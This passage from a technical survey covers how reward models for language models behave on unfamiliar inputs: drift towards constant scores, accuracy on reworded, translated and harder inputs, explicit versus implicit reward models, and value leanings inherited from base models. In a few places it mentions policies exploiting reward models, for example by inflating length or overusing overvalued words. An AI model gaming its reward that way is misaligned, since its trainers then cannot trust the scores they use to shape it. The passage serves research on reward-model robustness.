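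There were exceptions. When the researchers altered images of digits specifically to fool the classifier, the representations grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces and ran them through a network that estimates age. The predicted ages rose with the noise, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A very unusual input can therefore still produce an extreme output if it contains a lot of what the network responds to.

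The evidence for text is weak. Only one of the eight datasets was text, and the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified, in order to amplify the shift. A network is often less certain about inputs it gets wrong, so this selection may have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different changes to the input. Xu and colleagues kept the direction fixed and increased the distance. In their theory, Kang and colleagues capped the size of inputs and changed their content. A network can be linear along every ray and still have a small slope in most unfamiliar directions. Text comes from a fixed vocabulary and can't be scaled up like a numerical input, so drift towards a constant is the more natural guide to outputs on unfamiliar text. Linear growth is relevant where a network represents some quantity,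 such as length, by a number that can keep increasing.

### What this implies for reward models

Neither team tested reward models trained on comparisons, so the following steps are deductions.

With the weights $(0.1, 0.3)$ from the quality-and-length example, a response with quality 1 scores 1 at length 3 and 30.1 at length 100. The linear scoring layer does not limit how much the score grows with length.

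Many language models, however, rescale the last hidden state to a fixed length before the final layer. If the representation has $d$ numbers, the usual rule makes its length $\sqrt{d}$. Counting any learned rescaling as part of $\mathbf{u}$, the score becomes

$$r(x,y) = \sqrt{d}\;\|\mathbf{u}\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the representation and $\mathbf{u}$. No text can score above $\sqrt{d}\,\|\mathbf{u}\|$ or below its negative, and only the direction of the representation matters. With the same two weights and this normalization, the two responses above would score 0.45 and 0.43, so the extra length would no longer help.

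The bound stops scores from growing without limit but still allows large errors. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\|\mathbf{u}\| = 1$, the limit is 64 points, whereas a lead of 2 points is a strong preference. A representation pointing in a random direction would usually score within 2 points of zero. Scores near the limit require a representation nearly aligned with $\mathbf{u}$, which is very unlikely by chance but could result from a search for high scores.

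Normalization also changes how drift towards a constant would work. It prevents the last hidden state from shrinking, but the state's direction can become the same for all strange inputs if terms that do not depend on the input dominate the earlier layers. Every strange response would then get roughly the same score. That score would depend on the loss function.

Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a pair with equal scores has a loss of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, whatever the shared score is, so no constant is better than another. Suppose familiar responses to a prompt score between −2 and 2. The system will avoid strange responses if they all score −5, but prefer them to everything the labellers approved of if they all score 5. The loss is the same in both cases unless the comparisons pair strange responses with familiar ones. A penalty that centres scores on zero, like the one Eisenstein and colleagues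 used, would make zero the best constant, but the strange responses would still outscore every familiar response with a negative score.

Kang and colleagues built a classifier with a cautious default by training it to predict the reward for each possible action on a ten-class image task. The reward was +1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A class chosen without looking at the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. As the images became less like the training data, the predictions moved towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, and the system abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never abstained, and its average reward fell further below the reward-predicting system's as the shift grew. The cautious behaviour depended on numerical rewards with a fixed zero and on an option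 to abstain, both of which ordinary preference data lack.

Some reward models learn from numerical ratings with squared loss instead. The constant output that minimizes this loss is the average rating, which is at least well defined. The average is still not a cautious default, because an unfamiliar response that receives it outranks every familiar response with a below-average score.

### Accuracy and confidence

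In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model from the OpenAssistant project on human comparisons of English summaries. They then machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and tested it again. Besides accuracy, they measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80 of every 100 choices to which it gives a probability of 0.8.

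| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy much more than translating the prompt. LeVine and colleagues saw the same difference when they inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even with completely random prompts, accuracy fell less than they expected. This suggests that the model scored summaries partly on qualities that don't depend on the text being summarized.

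As the researchers corrupted more words in the responses, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident. With heavier corruption, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on normal text. This would happen if the model's scores drifted towards a constant, because two strings of nonsense would then get nearly equal scores and the model would give each a probability near one half of being preferred. It is unclear, though, whether the original human preference still applies to such heavily corrupted pairs. Good calibration on them also doesn't show how the model would score nonsense against a normal response.

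The researchers then tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the two scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2})$, which is high when both scores are low. When one ordinary pair was compared with one pair of translated responses, this measure was higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This model therefore tended to give translated responses lower scores. But the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain the constant added to every score for a prompt, so another reward model could fit the same comparisons with different constants that make the method useless.

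### Reworded inputs and new prompts

Later tests used larger reward models and a wider range of changes. Many start from *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark of prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench with 28 transformations that should not change the ranking, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. It tested ten of the top models on RewardBench, seven with a scoring layer and three that generate their verdicts as text. Accuracy dropped substantially for models of both types and all sizes. Among the seven scoring-layer models, the most accurate on the original inputs was no longer the best for 18 of the 28 transformations.

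Swapping answer formats exposed a flaw in both the models and the benchmark. In the mathematics questions, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from above 95% to 73%. Some of the more adversarial changes were designed to mislead, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of incorrect code. In many cases, adversarial changes pushed accuracy below 50%. Drift towards a constant cannot explain that, because equal scores would give about 50%. The models must have been responding to something that favoured the wrong answers, much like the network that predicted higher ages for noisy faces.

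Training can reduce this sensitivity. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on human ratings and added a penalty of $\alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$, where $\tilde{y}$ is a paraphrase of response $y$. On chat prompts, the average loss of accuracy under transformation fell from 15.3 points to 7.9, and most of the improvement came on transformations other than paraphrase. However, accuracy on the original chat prompts also fell, from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety prompts, the penalty lowered accuracy on the transformed inputs as well, from 75.3% to 73.1%. Razin and colleagues report that implicit reward models generalize less well than explicit ones.

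*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mostly new prompts from real users. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the older benchmark, but this drop does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar inputs. The new benchmark asks for the best of four responses instead of the better of two, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. A model that ranks the correct response above each wrong one 95% of the time, with independent errors, would rank it above all three only 86% of the time. About 9 of the 20 points could therefore come from the format, and some of the new categories are harder. The best model averaged 84.1% overall, but only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

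Malik and colleagues also tested whether these scores predict how useful a reward model is. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a 0.87 correlation with performance in best-of-16 selection. For reinforcement learning, they trained one policy with 17 reward models, and those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark worked about equally well. Results were significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts, even if its benchmark score was high.

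*Rewarding DINO* (2026) describes a robot reward model that takes camera images and a written task as input. Rephrasing the task lowered its pairwise accuracy by only 0.002, but the model generalized less well to a new task. After training on opening a drawer, it was tested on closing one, and it gave rewards throughout random movements that had almost always earned nothing.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared value models, which predict how well an unfinished response will turn out, that reason in text before giving an estimate with ones that output a number directly. The reasoning model had modestly lower error on familiar problems, and its advantage grew as problems became less like the training data, reaching more than 50% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. In the *reWordBench* tests, however, generating text did not make reward models robust to changes in wording.

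A reward can also stay accurate under the distribution shift that optimization causes by changing the policy. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small policy using a language model's probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and compared that reward with an answer key on all 25,600 answers from each run. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Longer answers did not receive higher rewards. Training was short and every question had a checkable answer, so the result may not extend to open-ended writing.

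### From easy problems to hard ones

If reward models transfer to harder problems, people could judge easy work and leave harder work to the model. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics with five levels of difficulty. They trained reward models only on levels 1 to 3, mostly to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. They then sampled many solutions to each test problem and chose the answer by a vote, weighting each solution by its reward model score. Weighted voting beat a simple majority vote, and its advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5. Hard solutions consist of many steps that may individually resemble easy ones, which could explain why the judgments transferred.

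Sun and colleagues found a similar effect in programming. When a reward model trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved completely rose to 10.7%, from 3.3% with a single program. On competition problems, it rose from 0% to 3%.

Reinforcement learning produced smaller gains on hard problems, where gains mattered most. One experiment trained a policy on problems of all levels, using only the reward model to reward solutions to the hard ones. The policy's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. A policy trained without hard problems or the reward model reached 14.1% on hard problems. With a different algorithm and dataset, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. The reward models evidently worked better for choosing among existing solutions than for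 training a policy to produce new ones.

*ProcessBench* (2024) tested models on finding errors in mathematical solutions and concluded that reward models that score individual steps had more trouble generalizing to challenging problems than language models prompted to criticize a solution. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) reports that one reward model trained on human step labels had an F1 score, a combined measure of accuracy, of 68.2 on school-level problems and 44.3 on olympiad-level ones. A newer reward model fell from 82.4 to 66.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024, also fell, from 93.2 to 82.4, so part of the decline reflects the difficulty of the problems rather than a failure to generalize.

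Results for language models in general are mixed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked problems in six datasets by how thousands of language models had performed on them. Neither training on easy problems nor training on hard ones consistently improved performance across the whole range of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that most ways of training on small graph problems improved performance on larger ones. But training on problems written one way barely improved performance on problems written another way, or made it worse. A change that looks superficial to a person can therefore matter more than an increase in difficulty, as it did when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats.

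### From English to other languages

Reward models trained in one language often work well in another, even though nearly every word is different. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) used such models to improve policies in a different language, testing summarization in six languages and dialogue in three. How often human judges preferred the improved policy to the original depended on the languages, with the highest rate above 70%. In some cases, a reward model trained in another language worked better than one trained in the policy's own language.

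The researchers suggest that a language mismatch between the policy and the reward model can protect against exploitation. If a Spanish reward model overvalues certain Spanish words, a Spanish policy can learn to use them, but an English reward model is less likely to overvalue the same words. The researchers found that a simple count of words predicted scores slightly better when a reward model scored text in its own language ($R^2$ of 0.65, compared with 0.63), but this difference is too small to show whether they are right.

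Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, compared reward models trained on 86,000 English comparisons with others trained on translations of the same data. They tested both on translated versions of *RewardBench*. In Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, the English-trained models were on average 2.6 to 6.0 points more accurate than the others. The difference varied widely by task; in Chinese, for example, one English-trained model was 26.7 points better on reasoning but 14 points worse on chat, where its 54.7% accuracy was close to chance. Errors in the translated training data may have lowered the other models' accuracy.

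An English-trained reward model can outperform one trained on translations and still be less accurate than it is in English. Hong and colleagues tested four existing reward models, which were 86.7% to 90.4% accurate in English but only 69.6% to 74.1% accurate in Chinese. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) found weaker transfer on translated comparisons from online forums. English-trained reward models were 57% to 68% accurate in Korean, Thai and Chinese, and in one case did no better than the language model they started from.

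To explain the transfer, Hong and colleagues examined how training changed the reward models' hidden representations. They gave each model the same passage in five languages and measured how far the five representations had collapsed into a single direction. Training on English kept the representations closest to the base model's, while training on Korean collapsed them most. The base model with the greater collapse also showed the larger advantage for English training. This evidence comes from only two base models, so it at most suggests that the ability to judge Korean text came mostly from pretraining, and that training on comparisons could preserve or damage it.

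## What the pretrained language model contributes

The transfer between languages suggests that much of how a reward model scores responses comes from pretraining. A short calculation can show how pretraining affects the scores of responses that no labeller saw. The base model's leanings on questions of value can enter the reward model in the same way, and researchers have measured some of them in public reward models.

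### How one comparison changes the scores of other responses

Razin and colleagues calculated what a single training step does to the score of a response outside the training data. They assumed that training changes only the scoring weights $\mathbf{u}$ and leaves the representation $\mathbf{h}$ fixed. For one comparison, the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ is

$$-g\,\big(\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big).$$

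The factor $g$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong choice. It is 0.5 when the two responses tie and 0.12 when the chosen one leads by 2 points. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta g\,(\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-})$ to $\mathbf{u}$, so the score of any other response $\bar{y}$ to any prompt $\bar{x}$ changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta g\,\big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; \mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-} \big\rangle.$$

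The score rises if the new response's representation aligns more closely with the chosen response's representation than with the rejected one's. The wording of a response affects the score only through its representation.

Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for agreement and one for formality, and a labeller chose "yes" at $(1, 0)$ over "no" at $(-1, 0)$. Subtracting "no" from "yes" gives $(2, 0)$. If the base model places "certainly" at $(0.9, 0.5)$, the score of "certainly" rises by $1.8\,\eta g$, nearly as much as the $2\,\eta g$ that "yes" gains. Another base model might represent "certainly" mainly as a formal word, at $(0.1, 0.9)$, and its score would then rise by only $0.2\,\eta g$. The labeller's choice is the same in both cases, so the increases differ only because pretraining placed "certainly" closer to "yes" in the first model than in the second.

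Adding up all the steps gives the score after training. If $r_0$ is the score before training and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected representations in pair $i$, then

$$r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = r_0(\bar{x},\bar{y}) + \sum_i a_i\, \langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\, \mathbf{d}_i \rangle,$$

where each $a_i$ is positive and records how much pair $i$ has moved the weights. Training determines the $a_i$, while the base model determines every inner product.

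If the entries of $\mathbf{u}$ have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the inner product of two responses' representations is also the prior covariance between their scores, so learning about one score is also learning about the other.

Training a whole reward model also changes $\mathbf{h}$, which adds terms that depend on the architecture and are harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues trained all the weights in their experiments to test whether the conclusions still held.

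### Why exact words matter more to an implicit reward model

Given the same comparison, an implicit reward model, which computes its reward from a language model's probabilities, learns differently. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model and produces an implicit one as a by-product.

With the representation fixed, training an implicit reward model changes only the matrix that turns representations into probabilities for the next token (a word or word fragment). This matrix has one row $\mathbf{U}_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary. If each response is a single token, the chosen response leads by

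$$\beta\,\langle \mathbf{U}_{y^+} - \mathbf{U}_{y^-},\, \mathbf{h}_x \rangle$$

minus the value of the same expression before training. A gradient step adds a multiple of $\mathbf{h}_x$ to the chosen token's row and subtracts it from the rejected token's row, and no other row changes. Two tokens that never appeared as training responses therefore keep equal rewards for ever, even if one means "yes" and the other means "no".

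Longer responses share some tokens, which complicates the update. It compares every position $k$ in the new response with every position $l$ in a training response, and multiplies the inner product of the two contexts by a coefficient. Writing $\bar{y}_k$ and $y_l$ for the tokens at those positions, and $\bar\pi$ and $\pi$ for the model's predictions there, the coefficient is

$$\rho_{k,l} = \mathbb{1}[\bar{y}_k = y_l] - \pi(\bar{y}_k) - \bar\pi(y_l) + \langle \bar\pi, \pi \rangle.$$

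The coefficient is positive when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token is likely in the other's context, as synonyms are. Suppose the model gives "yes" and "sure" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts, and the chosen response was "yes". The coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5$ for "yes" and $0 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.5 = -0.5$ for "sure". Learning that "yes" is a good answer therefore lowers the reward for "sure", because the two probabilities must sum to one and raising one lowers the other.

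Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about reward models trained on single-token responses. It assumes a fixed representation and training data that both the implicit and explicit reward models can rank perfectly. Gradient descent with a small enough learning rate then drives the training loss of both models towards zero. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50%, counting a tie as half right. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least those pairs that the maximum-margin weights rank correctly. If the base model represents the new tokens misleadingly, this guarantee may cover none of the pairs.

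### Tests on paraphrases and new subjects

Razin and colleagues tested the theory in a simple case, using prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement, 80 for training and 40 for testing. They wrote four chosen responses that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models and tested them on paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" paired with "I lean toward nope".

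Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, but on the paraphrases the explicit models' accuracy was 1.0 and the implicit models' was about 0.02. The researchers also calculated the maximum-margin weights from the language models' representations before any reward training. These weights ranked every paraphrased pair correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of pairs for the others, so the pretrained representations already contained what the explicit models needed to generalize.

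The implicit models did far worse than the 50% in the theorem, whose assumptions this experiment did not meet. The wording may have contributed, since both agreeing paraphrases start with "My", as do half of the rejected training responses and none of the chosen ones. A model that learned to make "My" less likely would give the agreeing paraphrases lower rewards. That would still be a failure caused by reliance on individual words, but it makes 0.02 a poor estimate of how implicit models handle paraphrases in general.

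The researchers next trained six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4, and separately on 1,000 mathematics comparisons from RewardMATH. The table gives average accuracy. For the paraphrased and translated tests, GPT-4.1 rewrote the responses and left the prompts in English.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
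|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Chat | Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
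| Mathematics | Chat | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| Mathematics | Code | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. When the subject changed, they did no better or did worse, and on code the implicit models did better after either kind of training. Razin and colleagues do not settle what caused the reversal. A representation can group paraphrases correctly without containing a single direction that separates good responses from bad in both code and chat.

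Oddly, implicit models scored 73.7% on the mathematics part of RewardBench after training on chat, but only 51.5% after training on mathematics. The *reWordBench* tests revealed that correct and incorrect solutions in this part present their final answers in different formats, so the large differences between models may partly reflect how each kind of training made them respond to format.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) reported the weakness of implicit models earlier, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of model from three language models on each of three preference datasets, and tested each on five other datasets. On held-out data from the training dataset, the explicit model beat the implicit one in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets it did so in 95%, and the implicit models' accuracy was lower by 3% on average and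 by 7% at most.

The word-level account explains part of this result. It fits a test in which Lin and colleagues kept the prompts and took the responses from another language model. But explicit models also did better when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and the task was still summarization. Razin and colleagues saw no such advantage when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code. News and Reddit summaries may be similar enough for a shared representation to help, though neither team tested how similar two subjects have to be for that to happen.

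Lin and colleagues also found that the difference affects the trained policy. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model for two rounds, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label its new responses. Its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on an instruction-following test rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. This counts against another explanation for the gap, which is that the model has a harder job because the same network must do both. The model can score every correct answer ahead of the incorrect ones by $\delta$ without raising the correct answers' total probability by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.02$, that factor is about 7.4, so if the correct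 answers start with a total probability of one in a billion, the model may still almost never generate one.

They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. After training on 1,000 examples, implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, but could not produce a single valid route. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap also remained when they averaged the explicit model's representation over the whole response and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

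Generative reward models behaved more like explicit ones than implicit ones. Razin and colleagues tested a generative model that reads a question and a response and uses the probability of the word "Yes" as the reward. Because the reward always comes from the same output word, the particular words of the response affect it mainly through the model's representation. After training on chat, the model's accuracy on paraphrased and translated responses averaged 66.6%, compared with 66.5% for explicit models and 60.2% for implicit ones.

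### How the choice of base model affects accuracy

If a reward model depends this heavily on its base model's representation, reward models trained on the same comparisons should differ when their base models differ. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters on the same small preference dataset, chose a separate learning rate for each, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. More than half of the 30 leading reward models at the time used Meta's Llama 3 family. Replacing a Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved performance by 3% to 14%. Models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 2 families consistently did better.

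The language model's stage of training also affects the reward model built from it. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example answers and optimize it for preferences or correct solutions. Ahrabian and colleagues compared reward models built from several stages of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Starting point | Overall | Safety | Reasoning |
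|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 72.9% | 64.7% | 79.1% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 84.2% | 84.9% | 85.8% |
| After preference optimization | 81.6% | 82.3% | 80.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 80.2% | 83.5% | 78.5% |

Training on example answers raised safety accuracy by 20 points, even though the reward models all trained on the same comparisons. The later training stages lowered overall accuracy. Surprisingly, reinforcement learning on checkable answers did not help with reasoning, although it was meant to improve mathematics among other skills. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that 69% of RewardBench's reasoning questions concern code.

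Malik and colleagues likewise found that every fine-tuned version they tried was a better starting point for a reward model than the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model, as measured on RewardBench 2. Specific abilities from fine-tuning appeared to carry over to the reward model. This report therefore uses "pretraining" to mean all training before reward training, which may include training on other people's preference data.

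The size of these effects probably depends on the amount of preference data. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on a small dataset for a single pass, which gives the base model more influence over the learned reward. They acknowledge that larger datasets might change the results.

### Values that differ between model families

Accuracy benchmarks show where a base model helps. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looks for less welcome effects by asking reward models a question with no correct answer: "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study scored every token in the vocabulary as a response, about 128,000 for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma 2. This identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers with certainty, without sampling.

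All ten of the public reward models in the study ranked high on RewardBench, but they scored answers differently. One developer had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

Across all ten models, the evidence that base models caused such differences was weaker. Whether two reward models shared a base model explained about a quarter of the variation in how similarly they ranked the tokens. After Christian and colleagues controlled for similarity in RewardBench rank, little of that effect remained, with coefficients of 0.05 for base model and 0.69 for rank. However, rank and base model were hard to separate in this sample because three large Gemma-based models ranked highest, six Llama-based models came next, and a small Gemma-based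 model came last.

They also found that common English words tended to get higher scores than rare ones. After they adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever". They suggest that word frequencies might carry over from the base model, which had to learn them to predict text. Common words may also be better one-word answers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

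Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied the difference between "Love" and "Freedom" more systematically, using two categories from psychology. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", while communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "friends" and "love". The researchers took words for each category from a dictionary that psychologists had compiled and validated, and wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To limit computation, they scored only nouns from the dictionary on these prompts instead of the full vocabulary.

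On prompts to name the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on prompts to name the worst thing. The reversal matters because a model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the prompt would rank them high on both kinds. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

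The Llama-based models favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens in the full vocabulary, Llama-based models had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while Gemma-based models had 5 communion words and no agency words.

A second dictionary covered five moral concerns: authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The two model families ranked the words for all five differently when the prompt asked for the best thing, but only for care did the difference clearly reverse when it asked for the worst. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, so those differences may reflect something about the words other than the values they name.

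### Tracing the difference to the base models

If reward models inherit this difference, it should already exist in the language models they came from. Christian and colleagues calculated how likely a small Llama model and a small Gemma model were to answer the same 54 prompts with each of 82 nouns that were single tokens in both vocabularies. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the original versions, which had learned only to predict text, showed the same pattern as the reward models.

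To compare whole vocabularies, they used the idea behind implicit reward models. The log of the ratio between two language models' probabilities is the reward that would turn one model into the other. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, the reward that leads from Gemma to Llama is proportional to $\log q - \log p$. This measure can be very large for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it by the average probability:

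$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p).$$

Suppose one token's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and another's from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-9}$. The unweighted measure is 3.9 for the first token and 6.9 for the second. The weighted measure is about 1.0 for the first and almost zero for the second. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the weighted measure recovered all ten.

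In a comparison of Llama with Gemma on "the greatest thing ever", "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size.

This strongly suggests a common origin but does not show how a language model's probabilities become a reward model's scores. An ordinary explicit reward model no longer has the layer that produces those probabilities, so the leaning must enter through the representation. The one-step update suggests how this could happen. If labellers approve of kind, thoughtful answers, training raises the scores of whatever the base model represents as similar to them. The Gemma and Llama models may differ in whether they represent such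 answers as closer to "love" or to "freedom". Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation and say finding the mechanism will require looking inside the networks.

### How many comparisons it takes to outweigh the base model

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base models, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama (3 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) and used the same data and training settings for both. One set of runs used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback collection. Another used all 77,000 from the Skywork dataset. During training, they repeatedly scored the full vocabulary on "the greatest thing ever".

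In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama families was widest at the start and narrowed during training. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors". The Llama-based model raised its score for "families" and lowered it for "accuracy". The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained.

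Models trained on more data ended training with a smaller gap between Llama and Gemma, and the choice of dataset made little difference. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Each run passed through its data twice, so runs with more comparisons also took more training steps, from roughly 1,600 to 13,000. The experiment therefore does not fully separate the effect of more data from that of longer training, although the early levelling off in the Skywork runs suggests that extra steps alone would not have closed the gap.

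Two other results show that 100,000 is not a general threshold. In an exploratory test, a reward model based on Qwen2.5 favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based model and the other two did not close with the largest dataset, and if anything it seemed to widen during the Skywork run.

The other result comes from a public pair of reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that another team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The two still differed strikingly on agency and communion. Their training included a regularizer that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and it might also have preserved the base model's leanings. This explanation is a guess, because there is only one such pair and no matching pair trained without the regularizer.

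The number of comparisons is probably the wrong quantity to count. In a simple Bayesian model, suppose the reward includes a weight for agency over communion, and two base models start with different expected values for it. Each has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. A comparison whose responses differ by one unit on this feature and are otherwise equal carries information of at most $1/4$ about the weight. After $n$ such comparisons, the share of the original gap that remains is roughly

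$$\frac{1}{1 + n/4}.$$

After ten relevant comparisons, 29% of the gap remains, and after 100, 4% remains. If only one comparison in 10,000 is relevant (a proportion invented for illustration), a dataset of 100,000 contains ten, so a huge dataset can still leave much of the base model's leaning in place. A few hundred comparisons about agency and communion might reduce that leaning more than another 100,000 ordinary ones. Christian and colleagues list targeted corrections of this kind as future work.

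### How far the findings extend

One-word answers make an exhaustive search possible, but they are unlike most of what labellers compare. They are close to out-of-distribution inputs for a reward model, where the implicit prior should have the most influence. The same models might agree much more about two long answers to a practical question. The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues also examined longer responses, using the reward model's gradient to search for high-scoring strings of tokens. The results resembled the one-word findings, but most of this evidence is qualitative, and many of the highest-scoring strings were ungrammatical or full of emojis.

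The controlled runs also used one prompt, small models and low-rank adaptation, which trains a compact set of corrections to the base model instead of changing all its weights freely. Full training might erase more of the base model's leanings. The public reward models were larger, up to 27 billion parameters, and showed the same difference between Llama and Gemma, but their training was not controlled.

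Christian and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards either. They infer an effect on policies from the highest-scoring tokens, which is reasonable because optimization favours high scores. The effect could be larger when the policy and the reward model come from the same family. The KL penalty keeps the policy close to its own base model, so both parts of the objective may favour the same words. Suppose a policy starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "Love" over "Freedom", and the reward model scores "Love" 0.2 points higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds by $e^2$, to about 30 to 1. But Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked better when the two models shared a base model, so mixing families to avoid this effect could make training less effective.

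### Whether the base model's influence is a defect

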